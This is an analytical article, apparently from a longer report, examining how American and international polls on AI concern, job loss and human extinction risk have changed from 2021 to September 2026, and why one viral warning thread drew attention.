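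People who follow AI closely reacted before Coxon wrote anything, as would be expected if the summer's incidents were the cause. The Sanders bill, the British committee's questions and the minister's statement all came first. But the incidents don't explain why the letter of late July, published soon after the Hugging Face hack, got so much less attention than one man's thread six weeks later.

The February figures show the kind of large differences between similar posts that chance would produce. In an experiment published in 2006, Matthew Salganik, Peter Dodds and Duncan Watts let more than 14,000 people choose songs to download on a website. They split the people who could see others' choices into eight separate groups. Different songs became hits in different groups, though the best songs seldom did badly and the worst seldom did well. Early attention probably brings posts on X more attention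 in a similar way.

The repost counts also suggest that most of Coxon's extra audience came from X's recommendations and from news coverage, rather than from people passing the post on. Sharma's post had one repost for about every 200 views and Coxon's had one for about every 1,000, although the two counts cover different lengths of time. Coxon also had help at the start. The blogger reports that *The Wall Street Journal* published an exclusive quoting him 18 minutes before the thread appeared, and that three accounts devoted to AI policy shared the thread within 15 minutes.

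Coxon's wording also differed, in that he said everyone could die and gave a date, while Leike wrote about a company's priorities and Sharma about a world with many troubles. The five cases differ in too many ways to isolate one explanation. Most likely, the incidents and Hubinger's reply made the warning easier to believe, anger about data centers made politicians more willing to respond, and much of the jump from 6 million views to 169 million was luck.

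### The charge that warnings are marketing

Many critics think AI companies gain from frightening people. Ball's *We're all going to die, but not from AI* argues that the industry itself imposed the story of AI destroying humanity. Tenbarge's *I don't believe AI will kill us all* (2026) describes a "billionaire campaign to profit from your panic". Republicans in Congress also regarded the warnings as "a blatant money grab", according to the headline of Raw Story's *'I'm not buying it'* (2026).

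There is a good case that the warnings serve the interests of the companies that issue them. A warning that makes a product sound powerful may attract investors, and Axios noted that when Hubinger replied to Coxon, Anthropic was weeks away from a share sale that could value it at $2 trillion. The warnings did the companies little harm, because they kept building. The remedy they propose could also help them. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, calls Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry shapes the rules to suit itself. Audits and risk assessments have fixed costs, which a large company with one family of models can absorb and a small firm with many specialized models cannot. Sacks's argument would hold even if Amodei sincerely believed his own warning.

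The people who gave the warnings often did so at a personal loss. Coxon gave up his shares in Anthropic, and Hinton gave up his job at Google. Bostrom and others were writing about dangerous superintelligence long before Anthropic or OpenAI existed, so the companies did not invent the idea. The British institute that warned Burnham does not sell AI models. Anthropic's first reaction also did not look much like a campaign to spread fear. When CNN asked for comment, the company pointed to Hubinger's reassuring follow-up post. Amodei has since asked for the government to have the power to block training, including at his own company, and VandeHei and Allen report that Anthropic delayed training its next model by six weeks.

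Some replies to the charge of marketing are stronger than others. Coxon's sacrifice is evidence about his own motives, but his former employer may still profit from the alarm. A six-week delay is real but small. Lifland (2026), writing in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* for a group that wants AI research paused as soon as possible, thinks that Amodei's plan falls well short and that reducing the risk to a very low level would take many years of slower development. If marketing were the whole explanation, though, people outside the companies and people leaving them would not be giving the same warning. The most defensible version of the charge is that companies choose when and how to repeat a fear that many of their staff really hold. Either way, whether a warning helps or hurts the speaker does not show whether it is true.

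### Who pays to spread the message

Both sides of the argument have rich backers. The Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit that campaigns against the uncontrolled development of AI, pays people to make online videos and other content about AI's dangers. Its largest known gift was cryptocurrency, valued by Politico at about $665 million, from Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the Ethereum network. Politico reported in 2023 that Open Philanthropy, a foundation funded mainly by a Facebook co-founder, was funding fellows who worked on AI policy in congressional offices through another organization. The British campaign group ControlAI published the September letter from MPs and peers. Some of Coxon's critics suggested that similar money was behind his thread, but the blogger who examined their claims found the evidence weak.

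The industry has spent heavily on elections. In August 2025 *The Wall Street Journal* reported that investors and executives were launching Leading the Future, a network of political action committees, with more than $100 million to oppose candidates who favor strict regulation of AI. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, an opposing group that supports safeguards. American law requires far more disclosure of campaign donations than of payments to video makers, and the two serve different purposes, so nobody can say which side spends more on shaping what people see online.

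The two sides only partly correspond to industry and its critics. Greg Brockman, one of the main backers of Leading the Future, joined Altman in November 2026 in asking for limits on superintelligence.

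## How public concern about AI has changed in repeated surveys

Pollsters seldom repeat a question about AI. Our World in Data, a research website, lists two recurring YouGov surveys among the few sources for studying American attitudes over time. One covers automation at work, and the other covers whether robots will surpass human intelligence. Pew has the best series on general worry about AI, and McClain and Park give its results for all six years.

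| Americans' feelings about AI's spread in daily life | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More concerned than excited | 37% | 38% | 52% | 51% | 50% | 52% |
| Both equally | 45% | 46% | 36% | 38% | 38% | 37% |
| More excited than concerned | 18% | 15% | 10% | 11% | 10% | 9% |

The share of respondents who were concerned rose by 15 points in five years, and 14 of those points came between the 2022 and 2023 waves, which were less than eight months apart. *Concerns About Artificial Intelligence on the Rise*, a summary by the advocacy group America's New Majority Project, dates the first of these waves to December 2022, and Pew carried out the second at the start of August 2023. Every change since then has been one or two points, which could be due to chance. Pew interviewed 5,023 people in 2025 and 3,488 in 2026, so the margin of error on the change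 between those years is at least 2.2 points.

OpenAI had released ChatGPT about two weeks before the December wave, and most Americans had not yet tried it. Over the following months, the company released GPT-4, an open letter called for a six-month pause in training more powerful models, Hinton left Google, and the Center for AI Safety published its statement on extinction. Hollywood screenwriters went on strike, partly over AI, and the surge of AI news that Ryazanov and colleagues measured was under way. All of this happened between two consecutive Pew surveys, so the figures cannot show which event mattered most, or whether people were reacting to the warnings or to the product.

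Pew's report on the 2023 wave rules out growth in the share of Americans who had heard a lot about AI as the explanation for the rise in concern. That share grew by seven points between the waves, to 33%, but in December 2022 these people had been less concerned than average, at 31%. If nobody had changed their mind, the group's growth would have lowered the national figure slightly. Instead, concern rose by 16 points among people who had heard a lot about AI and by 19 among those who had heard a little. People in both groups had changed their minds, or had come to think of something different when they heard "AI", even though Pew kept the wording the same. A respondent in 2021 may have pictured a driverless car, and one in 2023 a program that could write her reports.

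Concern also jumped outside the United States. In its AI Monitor survey, the polling company Ipsos asks people in about 30 countries whether products and services that use AI make them nervous. On average, 39% agreed in results published in early 2022, 52% in 2023 and 50% in 2024. The pattern is nearly the same as Pew's, although Ipsos left a longer gap between its first two surveys and slightly changed its list of countries.

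### Why other series moved later

Other pollsters found large changes after 2023. The Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) asked whether AI would do more good than harm or more harm than good in people's day-to-day lives. The share choosing more harm rose from 44% in April 2025 to 55% in March 2026, and was 53% in the Quinnipiac University Poll of September 2026. According to Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), the share who thought AI did more harm than good in surveys by Gallup and Bentley University fell from 40% in 2023 to 31% in 2025, then rose to 39% in 2026.

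YouGov (2025) found that the share of Americans who expected AI to have negative effects on society rose steeply, from 34% in December 2024 to 40% in March 2025 and 47% in June. During this period, Pew's figure was flat and Gallup's was low. The Annenberg Public Policy Center found no clear change between its two 2026 waves in views of AI's impact on the country over the next ten years. The five survey series differ in several ways.

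| Pollster | Subject of the question | Middle answer offered? | Respondents | Negative answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew | Feelings about AI's growing use in daily life | Yes | Randomly recruited panel | 52% (2023), 50% (2025), 52% (2026) |
| Quinnipiac University Poll | Harm or good in one's own daily life | No | New random telephone sample each time | 44% (April 2025), 55% (March 2026), 53% (September 2026) |
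| Gallup | Harm or good to society | Yes | Randomly recruited panel | 40% (2023), 31% (2025), 39% (2026) |
| YouGov | Effects on society | Yes | Opt-in panel | 34% (December 2024), 47% (June 2025) |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center | Impact on the country over ten years | Yes | Randomly recruited panel, mostly the same people twice | 42% (February–March 2026), 39% (June–July 2026) |

The surveys' dates explain some of the disagreement. Quinnipiac's rise came between April 2025 and March 2026, and Annenberg began interviewing in February 2026, when most of that rise had probably happened. Neither found any increase after March. Gallup's reversal also came between its 2025 and 2026 surveys. The three organizations' results are therefore consistent with attitudes toward AI becoming more negative some time after the spring of 2025 and levelling off by the summer of 2026.

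Pew is the exception, perhaps because of its wording. Gallup asks what AI does, while Pew asks how its spread makes people feel. Someone could have stayed uneasy from the summer of 2023 to 2025 but decided by then that AI had not yet done much damage. That person would have moved to the middle on Gallup's question without changing their answer to Pew's. Pew's question also compares concern with excitement without measuring the strength of either, so someone who was mildly more concerned than excited in 2023 and is badly frightened now would give the same answer both times.

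Quinnipiac's question makes changes look larger because it has no middle answer. Respondents who think the harm and the good are nearly equal have to choose a side, and a small change of mood can change their answer. In Gallup's 2026 survey, 52% chose the middle answer, 39% more harm and 9% more good. Quinnipiac's figures that March were 55% for harm and 34% for good, with 11% giving no opinion. If the two firms had interviewed the same people, about 16 of the 52 points in Gallup's middle group would have gone to harm, 25 to good and 11 to no opinion. One question is about society and the other about the respondent's own life, but the comparison suggests that many people who choose a middle answer would favor AI if they had to pick a side.

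Part of Quinnipiac's eleven-point rise also came from people who previously had no opinion, as the share giving none fell from 18% to 11% in a year. Among people who chose a side, the share choosing harm rose from 54% to 62%, so about eight of the eleven points remain. The Quinnipiac University Poll reported a margin of error of 3.3 points for its March survey. If the earlier margin was similar, chance alone would seldom produce a difference of more than about five points.

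YouGov's 13-point rise in early 2025 is harder to explain. It is far too large to be sampling error, since YouGov gives a margin of about four points for these surveys of about 1,100 people. YouGov's volunteers answer surveys online and may have seen AI-written text and faked images earlier than other people, so they may have soured on AI first. Or they may have reacted to something that most Americans never noticed. YouGov asked about the future of society, which people can expect to go badly even if they find AI harmless at home.

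The Annenberg survey can show how individuals' views changed, which the others can't, because 1,241 people answered in both waves, four months apart. The share expecting AI to have a negative impact fell by 2.4 points, though the true change could plausibly be anywhere between a fall of 7.2 points and a rise of 2.4. The correlation between a person's two answers was 0.64, where 1 would mean that everyone kept the same relative position, so quite a few people became more worried while others became less so. Opposition to new data centers nearby rose from 49% to 61%, with no matching rise in the share expecting a negative impact from AI, which is a reason not to treat opposition to data centers as a measure of fear.

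Quinnipiac published its September poll three weeks after Coxon's thread, the most widely seen warning about AI so far. Expected harm from AI in daily life was no higher than in March, so the thread had no noticeable effect on that expectation. Quinnipiac had not asked about human survival in March, so the 73% it found in September cannot show whether that fear had grown.

### The end of the human race

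YouGov has asked Americans several times how concerned they are that AI will "cause the end of the human race on Earth". The table combines those who were very concerned and those who were somewhat concerned.

| Date | Concerned |
|---|---|
| April 2023 | 46% |
| November 2023 | 43% |
| November–December 2024 | 36% |
| March 2025 | 37% |
| June 2025 | 43% |

The first figure is the most precise, because YouGov (2023) asked 20,810 adults. The question followed others about a pause in AI development, which might have made people more pessimistic. YouGov therefore repeated it that month without those earlier questions, and told respondents less about the danger beforehand. The result was again 46%.

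YouGov's (2023) November survey of 1,989 adults found that concern had fallen by three points, about as much as chance might produce. The fall to 36% a year later is well beyond chance. MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI*, which reported that survey, put concern at 49% among people who said they knew a great deal about AI. Ignorance was therefore not the main source of the fear, at least judging by how much people said they knew.

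Concern about extinction fell by ten points while concern about AI in daily life, as measured by Pew's question, did not fall. Perhaps the warnings of spring 2023 faded from the news and nothing revived them. Many people also tried a chatbot in those months and may have found it hard to imagine it killing them, but nobody tested either explanation at the time.

The recovery in 2025 is less certain than the fall. The rise from 37% in March to 43% in June is only just larger than the margin of error for a change between two surveys of that size, about 5.7 points. The rise was also partly a return to milder worry. The share who were somewhat concerned was 27% in both April 2023 and June 2025, but the share who were very concerned was 19% in 2023 and 16% in 2025.

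YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that between 2023 and September 2026, concern rose from 42% to 61% among American liberals and hardly changed among conservatives, going from 45% to 44%. Liberals are roughly a quarter of American adults, so their rise would have lifted the national figure by about five points if moderates' concern had stayed the same. The national figure fell and then rose over those three years, so the liberal rise cannot safely be attributed to the warnings of September 2026.

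In YouGov's *Vast majorities of Democrats and Republicans are concerned about technology's effect*, from early 2026, 41% were concerned that "a technology" would end the human race. This result is not part of the series because the question was worded differently. It therefore doesn't show that fear of AI had fallen since June 2025, even though consistent respondents should be at least as worried about technology in general as about AI.

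Roy Morgan's *Growing majority of Australians believe AI creates more problems than it solves* (2025) found that a quarter of Australians believed AI presented a risk of human extinction in the next 20 years, up from a fifth in 2023. The levels are not comparable with YouGov's, because Roy Morgan asked whether the risk existed and YouGov asked Americans how concerned they were, but the direction of change is. Between 2023 and 2025, Australian belief in the risk had risen while American concern had not.

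### Young adults

Pew's flat national figure since 2023 conceals two large changes that cancelled each other out.

| More concerned than excited, by age | 2021 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18–29 | 31% | 42% | 39% | 47% | 55% |
| 30–49 | 34% | 48% | 47% | 48% | 51% |
| 50–64 | 41% | 59% | 56% | 52% | 47% |
| 65 and over | 43% | 61% | 59% | 56% | 59% |

Adults under 30 were the least worried group in 2023 and are now among the most worried, after a rise of 13 points in three years. Worry fell almost as much among Americans aged 50 to 64, who are now the least worried. The youngest group had also been the most excited, but the share who were more excited than concerned fell from 25% in 2021 to 11% in 2026. The group's membership changes as people age, so someone who was 27 in 2021 is now in the next group. But too few people change groups in a year to explain the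 eight-point rise in worry among adults under 30 between 2025 and 2026.

Gallup found the same thing with a different question. Among adults under 30, the share who thought AI did more harm than good was 27% in 2024, 36% in 2025 and 47% in 2026. Their opinion of AI had started to worsen by 2025, when Gallup's national figure still showed little sign of alarm. The share of them who trusted businesses to use AI responsibly fell from 30% to 20% in the last year, and the share with no trust at all rose from 29% to 41%.

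Young adults were also the most likely to expect AI to have a negative impact on the country in both of Annenberg's 2026 waves. The share who did fell from 53% to 47% between the waves, but the group had only about 220 respondents, so a change of that size could easily be chance.

### Parties and ideologies

Republicans used to be more concerned about AI than Democrats, but by June 2025 the two parties were about equally concerned. Anderson and Bishop (2025), in *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life*, tracked answers to Pew's question by party, counting independents with the party they lean toward. The share of Democrats who were more concerned than excited rose from 31% in 2021 to 46% in 2023 and 51% in June 2025. Among Republicans, it fell from 59% in 2023 to 50% in June 2025.

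The Republican decline in concern fits the idea that people worry less about a technology when a president of their own party promotes it, as Trump has done since January 2025. Most of the Democratic rise needs another cause, because it happened by 2023, while Joe Biden was president. Trust in the government does follow party. In a Pew survey from March 2025, 54% of Republicans and 36% of Democrats trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively, and Democrats were more likely to trust the European Union than their own country.

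Democrats' and Republicans' answers converged on Pew's question about AI in daily life, while YouGov found liberals and conservatives equally worried about extinction in 2023 but 17 points apart in 2026. These findings are less contradictory than they seem, because Pew's comparison ends in June 2025 and YouGov has no reading between 2023 and 2026. Pew also compares parties, which include many moderates, rather than liberals and conservatives. If liberals became much more worried after mid-2025, Pew's next breakdown by party should show Democrats more worried than Republicans.

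Democrats and Republicans have moved in the same direction on what to do about AI. Between Annenberg's two survey waves in 2026, opposition to a data center nearby rose from 57% to 69% among Democrats and from 39% to 54% among Republicans. Majorities of both parties thought in both waves that the government had done too little to regulate AI. That share rose from 77% to 80% among Democrats and from 53% to 58% among Republicans, though these changes are small enough to be chance.

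### Jobs

Three pollsters have found that more Americans expect AI to destroy jobs.

| Expect AI to reduce the number of jobs | Earlier | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pew, over the next 20 years | 64% (2024) | 71% |
| Gallup, over the next 10 years | 73% (2025) | 79% |
| Quinnipiac University Poll, no period given | 56% (2025) | 70% |

Gallup gets higher figures than Pew even though it asks about a shorter period. Pew lets respondents say they are not sure, as 14% did in 2026, and some of them would probably guess that jobs would be lost if they had to answer. Quinnipiac's figure rose most, as the share of its respondents who expected more jobs fell from 13% to 7% and the share who expected no difference fell from 24% to 18%.

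Young adults also account for much of this change. In Pew's surveys, the share of people under 30 who expected fewer jobs rose from 61% in 2024 to 73% in 2026, while the share among people over 65 rose only from 58% to 63%. Gallup found a rise from 62% to 75% among people under 30 in a single year, but it also found a nine-point rise, to 84%, among those aged 45 to 59.

Only a minority of workers are concerned about losing their own job to AI. When the Quinnipiac University Poll asked employed Americans whether they were concerned that AI might make their job obsolete, 24% were very or somewhat concerned in May 2023, 21% in April 2025 and 30% in March 2026. Only the later rise exceeds sampling error. YouGov asked workers about losing their job or having their hours cut and found almost no change, with 35% concerned in both July 2023 and June 2025. The share who thought AI would reduce the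 number of jobs in their own industry fell from 48% in August 2024 to 31% by June 2025.

YouGov's figures seem to contradict the others because they end in June 2025, only two months after Quinnipiac's lowest reading. The pollsters agree that workers were fairly calm about their own jobs in the first half of 2025, and the evidence that workers became more worried comes from the following year.

### Other countries

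In spring 2025, Pew asked its question about concern and excitement over AI in 25 countries. *Concern and excitement about AI* (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025) reports that, across the countries, a median of 34% of adults were more concerned than excited, 42% were equally concerned and excited, and 16% were more excited than concerned. About half of adults were mainly concerned in the United States, Italy, Australia, Brazil and Greece, but only 16% were in South Korea. *Key findings about how Americans view artificial intelligence* (Faverio and Kikuchi, 2026) reports that concern is lower in many of the other 24 countries than in the United States. This survey compares countries at one time, so it cannot show a trend in any of them.

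Ipsos's repeated surveys found that people became more nervous about AI between 2022 and 2024, but also slightly more likely to think AI products had more benefits than drawbacks. The share who thought so rose from 52% to 55% on average, with increases of about ten points in Germany and France, eight in Britain and Canada, and four in the United States. Nervousness also rose in those five countries, so measuring fear alone would have missed the growing belief that AI was useful.

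The Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute ran similar national surveys in Britain in late 2022 and late 2024. The share of people who said laws and regulation would make them more comfortable with AI rose from 62% to 72%. In the same years, Ipsos found Britons more ready to see its benefits. YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* reported growing worry in September 2026.

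Australian opinion has become clearly more negative. In the Lowy Institute's *Risks and benefits of artificial intelligence* (2026), the share who think the risks to society outweigh the benefits has risen from 52% to 64% since 2024. Roy Morgan found in October 2025 that 65% thought AI created more problems than it solved, up eight points since 2023. Neither survey offered a middle answer, which, as with Quinnipiac's question, probably makes the changes larger than they would be on Pew's.

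Reports on these surveys often contrast fear of AI in the West with hope in Asia. In 2024, Ipsos found that 83% of respondents in China, 80% in Indonesia and 77% in Thailand thought AI products had more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 39% in the United States. None of the several proposed explanations fits every country.

Concern about AI may look lower in parts of Asia partly because of how Ipsos samples people. Ipsos interviews people online, and it warns that in countries such as China, India, Indonesia and Thailand its respondents are more urban, educated and connected than the population. According to Poushter and colleagues, people with less education and people who use the internet less are more likely to be mainly concerned, so leaving them out would make concern look lower than it is. But sampling may not fully explain the pattern, because South Korea, where nearly everyone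 is online, has the lowest share of mainly concerned people in Pew's survey, which used random samples.

Another possible explanation for South Korea's low figure is a tendency to choose middle answers. In 1995 the psychologists Chuansheng Chen, Shin-ying Lee and Harold Stevenson found that Japanese and Taiwanese students chose the midpoint of a rating scale more often than American students did. About six in ten South Koreans chose the middle answer to Pew's question. Such a tendency would reduce the number who say they are mainly concerned, but it should also reduce the number who say they are mainly excited. Among South Koreans who did take a side, slightly more were excited than concerned, whereas in the United States the concerned outnumber the excited by about five to one. A preference for middle answers can therefore explain part of the low figure, but not why South Koreans who took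 a side leaned slightly towards excitement.

Japanese respondents are among the least nervous about AI in Ipsos's surveys, but they are also among the least excited, which looks more like indifference than affection. Writers on Japan often point to religion and fiction to explain attitudes there, such as the Shinto idea that objects can have spirits, or the friendly robot hero Astro Boy. Shinto can't explain attitudes in Indonesia, where most people are Muslim, or in India.

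Economic growth better explains why people in some countries are less nervous about AI. People in China, India and Indonesia have seen new technology arrive along with higher incomes, and they may expect the same from AI. But Japan's economy has grown slowly since the 1990s, and its people are not nervous either. Age doesn't explain Japan's result either. Pew found that older adults worry more, and India and Indonesia have young populations, but Japan has one of the oldest in the world.

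The last explanation is trust in government. In Pew's survey, 89% of Indians and 74% of Indonesians trusted their own country to regulate AI well, compared with 44% of Americans and about one in five Greeks. If trust reduced concern, more trusting groups within a country should also be less concerned. This does not appear to hold in the United States, where Republicans trusted the country's regulation of AI far more than Democrats did in March 2025, but the two groups were equally concerned in June. Trust might still matter in countries where differences in trust are larger, but a comparison of 25 countries cannot separate its effect from those of other differences, such as income, age and history.

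### More use, less enthusiasm

Americans became more negative about AI while using it more. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) is based on a February survey of 5,119 adults. According to Tech Newsday's *Americans are using AI chatbots more than ever, but most remain skeptical* (2026), 49% of respondents used chatbots, up from 33% two years earlier, but only 16% expected AI to affect society positively over the next 20 years, while 40% expected a negative effect.

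AI use and concern about AI both rose among respondents to Quinnipiac's surveys. Between April 2025 and March 2026, the share who had used AI to research something they were curious about rose from 37% to 51%, and the share who had used it to analyze data rose from 17% to 27%. The share who expected AI to do harm in daily life rose by eleven points. Even as use grew, only about a fifth of respondents in both surveys thought they could trust information from AI most or almost all of the time. The share who thought the people and organizations leading AI development did not represent their interests rose from 37% to 47%.

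At any one time, people who use AI are less worried about it than people who don't. In YouGov's June 2025 survey, about a third of Americans used AI tools at least weekly. Of these, 27% expected a negative effect on society, compared with 47% of the whole sample, which implies about 56% among everyone else. If the weekly users had grown to half the population and nobody in either group had changed their views, the national figure would have fallen to

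0.5 × 27% + 0.5 × 56% ≈ 42%.

More use should therefore have lowered public concern by about five points. Most survey series show concern rising instead, so either people within the groups became more negative or new users kept the doubts they already had. The second explanation is quite likely, because the first people to take up a tool usually like it, while some later users take it up because an employer, a teacher or a search engine has put it in front of them.

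AI use may not rise steadily, either. In Annenberg's surveys, the share of respondents who used AI almost every day fell from 22% to 16% between late winter and summer 2026, and the share who had not used it in the past month rose from 16% to 21%. Most respondents took part in both surveys. School and university holidays may explain some of the drop, and a third survey during term time would help show whether they do.

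Adults under 30 are the clearest example of a group that both uses AI and distrusts it. McClain and Park report that most of them use chatbots and that they are as likely to say these tools hurt their own creativity as help it.

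## What polls about human extinction measure

In April 2023, 46% of Americans told YouGov that they were concerned about AI ending the human race. In another survey that month, 9% thought AI was at least moderately likely to cause human extinction within ten years. Opinion can't have changed that much in a few weeks, so most of the gap must come from differences in the questions, the answer options and the people who answered.

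### Two polls in April 2023

In the second and more careful of its two polls that month, held from 7 to 11 April, YouGov asked 1,000 adult citizens about AI and eight other possible causes of extinction. People first said how likely AI was to end humanity. The 10% who answered "impossible" skipped the next question, about how concerned they were.

The lower figure comes from Rethink Priorities (2023), a research organization that advises charities and foundations. It surveyed 2,444 American adults on a single day (its report gives the date as 14 April in one place and 21 April in another). It recruited them through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies, and used a statistical model to adjust the results to the population.

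| Question, April 2023 | Pollster | Result |
|---|---|---|
| How concerned are you about AI ending the human race? | YouGov | 46% very or somewhat |
| How likely is AI to end it, with no time limit? | YouGov | 44% very or somewhat |
| How likely is extinction from AI within 50 years? | Rethink Priorities | 22% moderately or more |
| How likely is extinction from AI within 10 years? | Rethink Priorities | 9% moderately or more |
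| Which cause of extinction is the likeliest? | Rethink Priorities | 4% chose AI |

Rethink Priorities criticized the word "concerned" because it can mean that people think an outcome is probable, think it would be terrible or feel anxious about it. The objection is fair, but it explains little of this gap, since nearly as many of YouGov's respondents called extinction by AI likely as said they were concerned about it. The distinction mattered more for other threats. For example, 62% thought an act of God was at least somewhat likely to end humanity, but only 42% were concerned about it.

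The time limit explains more of the difference between polls. When a question sets no limit, a respondent who calls extinction likely may be thinking of the year 5000. About half of YouGov's respondents thought humanity was at least somewhat likely to end within a thousand years, from any cause, but only 18% thought so about the next ten years. In the Rethink Priorities survey, shortening the period from 50 years to 10 cut the share who thought extinction from AI was at least moderately likely from 22% to 9%. This is the cleanest comparison in the table because only the period changed.

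The drop from 44% to 22% has several possible causes. Rethink Priorities set a limit of 50 years. It also offered "slightly likely" as an answer and did not count it in the 22%. Someone who told YouGov that extinction was "somewhat likely" might well have chosen "slightly likely" in the Rethink Priorities poll. The two organizations also drew on different pools of online volunteers.

Rethink Priorities also asked how much people worried in their daily lives about AI's negative effects on themselves and society. It estimated that 72% worried only a little or not at all and fewer than 10% worried a lot. Most of the 46% who told YouGov they were concerned probably did not worry about it a lot in their daily lives.

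YouGov found another sign that the question itself produces some of the concern. Before naming any cause, it asked people how concerned they were about the human race ending, and 43% were at least somewhat concerned. Later in the same survey, 46% were concerned about AI causing extinction and 66% about nuclear weapons causing it. Taken literally, these answers are inconsistent, because anyone who fears extinction by nuclear weapons fears extinction. Psychologists call this the conjunction fallacy. A specific story can seem more likely than the general event that includes it because the story is easier to picture.

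Young adults were also more concerned than older adults about humanity ending from any cause, not just from AI. Among adults under 30, 60% were concerned about AI ending humanity and 62% about humanity ending from any cause, compared with 30% and 29% of those 65 and over. But older and younger adults were equally concerned about nuclear weapons, so the young did not simply give more alarmed answers to everything.

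### A named threat, a list and a blank space

When pollsters ask about threats one at a time, a respondent can be concerned about all of them, as one in ten of YouGov's respondents were. When people can pick only a limited number of threats from a list, they have to compare them. An open question requires people to think of the threats themselves.

In August 2025, YouGov (2025) gave 1,128 adult citizens a list of eleven causes and asked them to pick up to three that were most likely to bring about human extinction. Rethink Priorities used an open question between 31 July and 2 August 2024, asking 1,452 adults in Britain to name three things most likely to cause "the extinction of humanity in the next 100 years". Software sorted the answers into categories, and researchers checked the results by hand.

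| Cause of extinction | Concerned, asked about each (U.S., April 2023) | Chosen from a list (U.S., August 2025) | Named unprompted (Britain, 2024) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war or weapons | 66% | 55% | 42% |
| Climate change | 52% | 34% | 58% |
| Pandemic | 53% | 26% | 37% |
| Asteroid or similar | 37% | 22% | 25% |
| AI | 46% | 16% | 9% |
| Alien invasion | 25% | 2% | not reported |

Alien invasion is a useful control because there is so little reason to expect one. When YouGov asked about it directly, a quarter of Americans said they were concerned, and a quarter called it at least somewhat likely to wipe out humanity. When people had to choose from a list, the share fell to 2%. Some of the 46% for AI presumably also comes from people who readily agree when asked about a single threat, but most of it probably does not, since AI kept about a third of its share on the list while aliens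 kept less than a tenth.

Neither of the first two columns gives the true level of fear. A person who is terrified of AI but thinks nuclear war, climate change and a pandemic are all more likely would not choose AI from the list. But the two formats produce results different enough to mislead anyone who compares headlines. YouGov's list put AI at 16%. Two months later, in October 2025, a YouGov survey of 1,770 adults for Yahoo News found that 53% thought AI somewhat or very likely to destroy humanity, according to SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026).

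Comparing the British study with an earlier YouGov poll helps to separate a fear that people already have from one they accept when a pollster suggests it. When YouGov gave Britons a list in 2023, about 17% chose AI, nearly twice the 9% who wrote it in when the British study asked an open question the following year. Climate change was more common in the open study, where 58% wrote it in, than in the YouGov poll, where 38% chose it. Most people in the open study gave three answers, while YouGov's respondents seem to have averaged about two choices. This should have made every threat more common in the open study, but AI was still less common there.

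Rethink Priorities offers two explanations. People may not think of AI until someone mentions it, or they may think of it but worry about looking silly. Its 2023 American survey included a rough test for embarrassment. It asked people to guess what share of the population thought extinction from AI was at least moderately likely within ten years, on the theory that they would be more candid about others than about themselves. The average guess was 18%, twice the 9% who said they held that view themselves. Some people may have been hiding their own belief, or they may have overestimated how frightened others were.

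Limiting respondents to three answers also distorts comparisons between groups. In the August 2025 survey, 18% of Republicans and 12% of Democrats chose AI. But 56% of Democrats used one of their choices on climate change, compared with 12% of Republicans, so Republicans had more choices left for other threats. Rethink Priorities suspected the same effect in Britain, where voters for the right-wing party Reform UK were the most likely to name AI and among the less likely to name climate change.

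Nobody seems to have published 2026 results from a list or an open question. YouGov labels its list a tracking question, so a new round would show whether AI has moved up since August 2025 or people have become more worried about everything.

### September 2026

Three well-known polls asked Americans about harm from AI in the weeks after Jacob Coxon's thread of 8 September.

| | What people judged | Answers | Sample and dates |
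|---|---|---|---|
| Politico | The risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity | 17% almost certain, 20% significant, 26% moderate | 2,064 adults online, 13–15 September |
| CBS News | Whether AI models will act on their own to harm people | Most worried that they will | Americans, published 18 September |
| Quinnipiac University Poll | Whether future AI systems could threaten human survival | 38% very concerned, 35% somewhat, 14% not so concerned, 11% not at all | Adults nationally, published 30 September |

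Politico's pollster, the London firm Public First, interviewed people five to seven days after the thread. CBS News and Quinnipiac probably interviewed people after it too, and Quinnipiac introduced its results by mentioning "recent warnings about rogue AI agents". None of the three has a comparable figure from before the thread.

The polls also set different thresholds. In CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), the worry was about AI models harming people, which would include a model that hurt a few dozen. Quinnipiac University Poll reported concern that AI could "potentially threaten" human survival, and someone who puts the chance at one in a thousand could sensibly be somewhat concerned. Politico's respondents had to judge how large the risk was, which is harder without forming some view of probability.

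In Politico's poll, 63% of respondents saw at least a moderate risk, and 37% called the risk significant or almost certain. The Express Tribune rounded the larger figure up to "about two-thirds", and Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026) presented it as a measure of fear, although the question was about risk.

Respondents also had different dangers in mind. In the Quinnipiac University Poll, 52% were more worried about humans using AI to harm humanity and 33% about AI agents acting on their own. Many of the 73% who were concerned about survival may therefore have been thinking of terrorists or governments armed with AI rather than the runaway superintelligence Coxon and Hubinger wrote about.

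The size of the party gap also varied with the question. In Politico's poll, 70% of Kamala Harris voters saw at least a moderate risk, compared with 60% of Trump voters. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), based on a survey of 18–21 September, reports that 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious. One poll compared voters and the other compared parties, but the level of risk each question asked about probably matters more. Many Republicans will accept that there is a moderate risk but won't call it "very serious".

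Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, reports a question from the same month that did not mention extinction. AP-NORC interviewed 2,140 adults from its randomly recruited panel on 24–28 September, and 64% said AI was developing too quickly in the United States. Almost exactly the same share told Politico's pollster that they saw at least a moderate risk of destruction. The two groups may not be the same people, but the similar shares suggest that about two-thirds of Americans were wary of AI that month and would say so in answer to many different questions.

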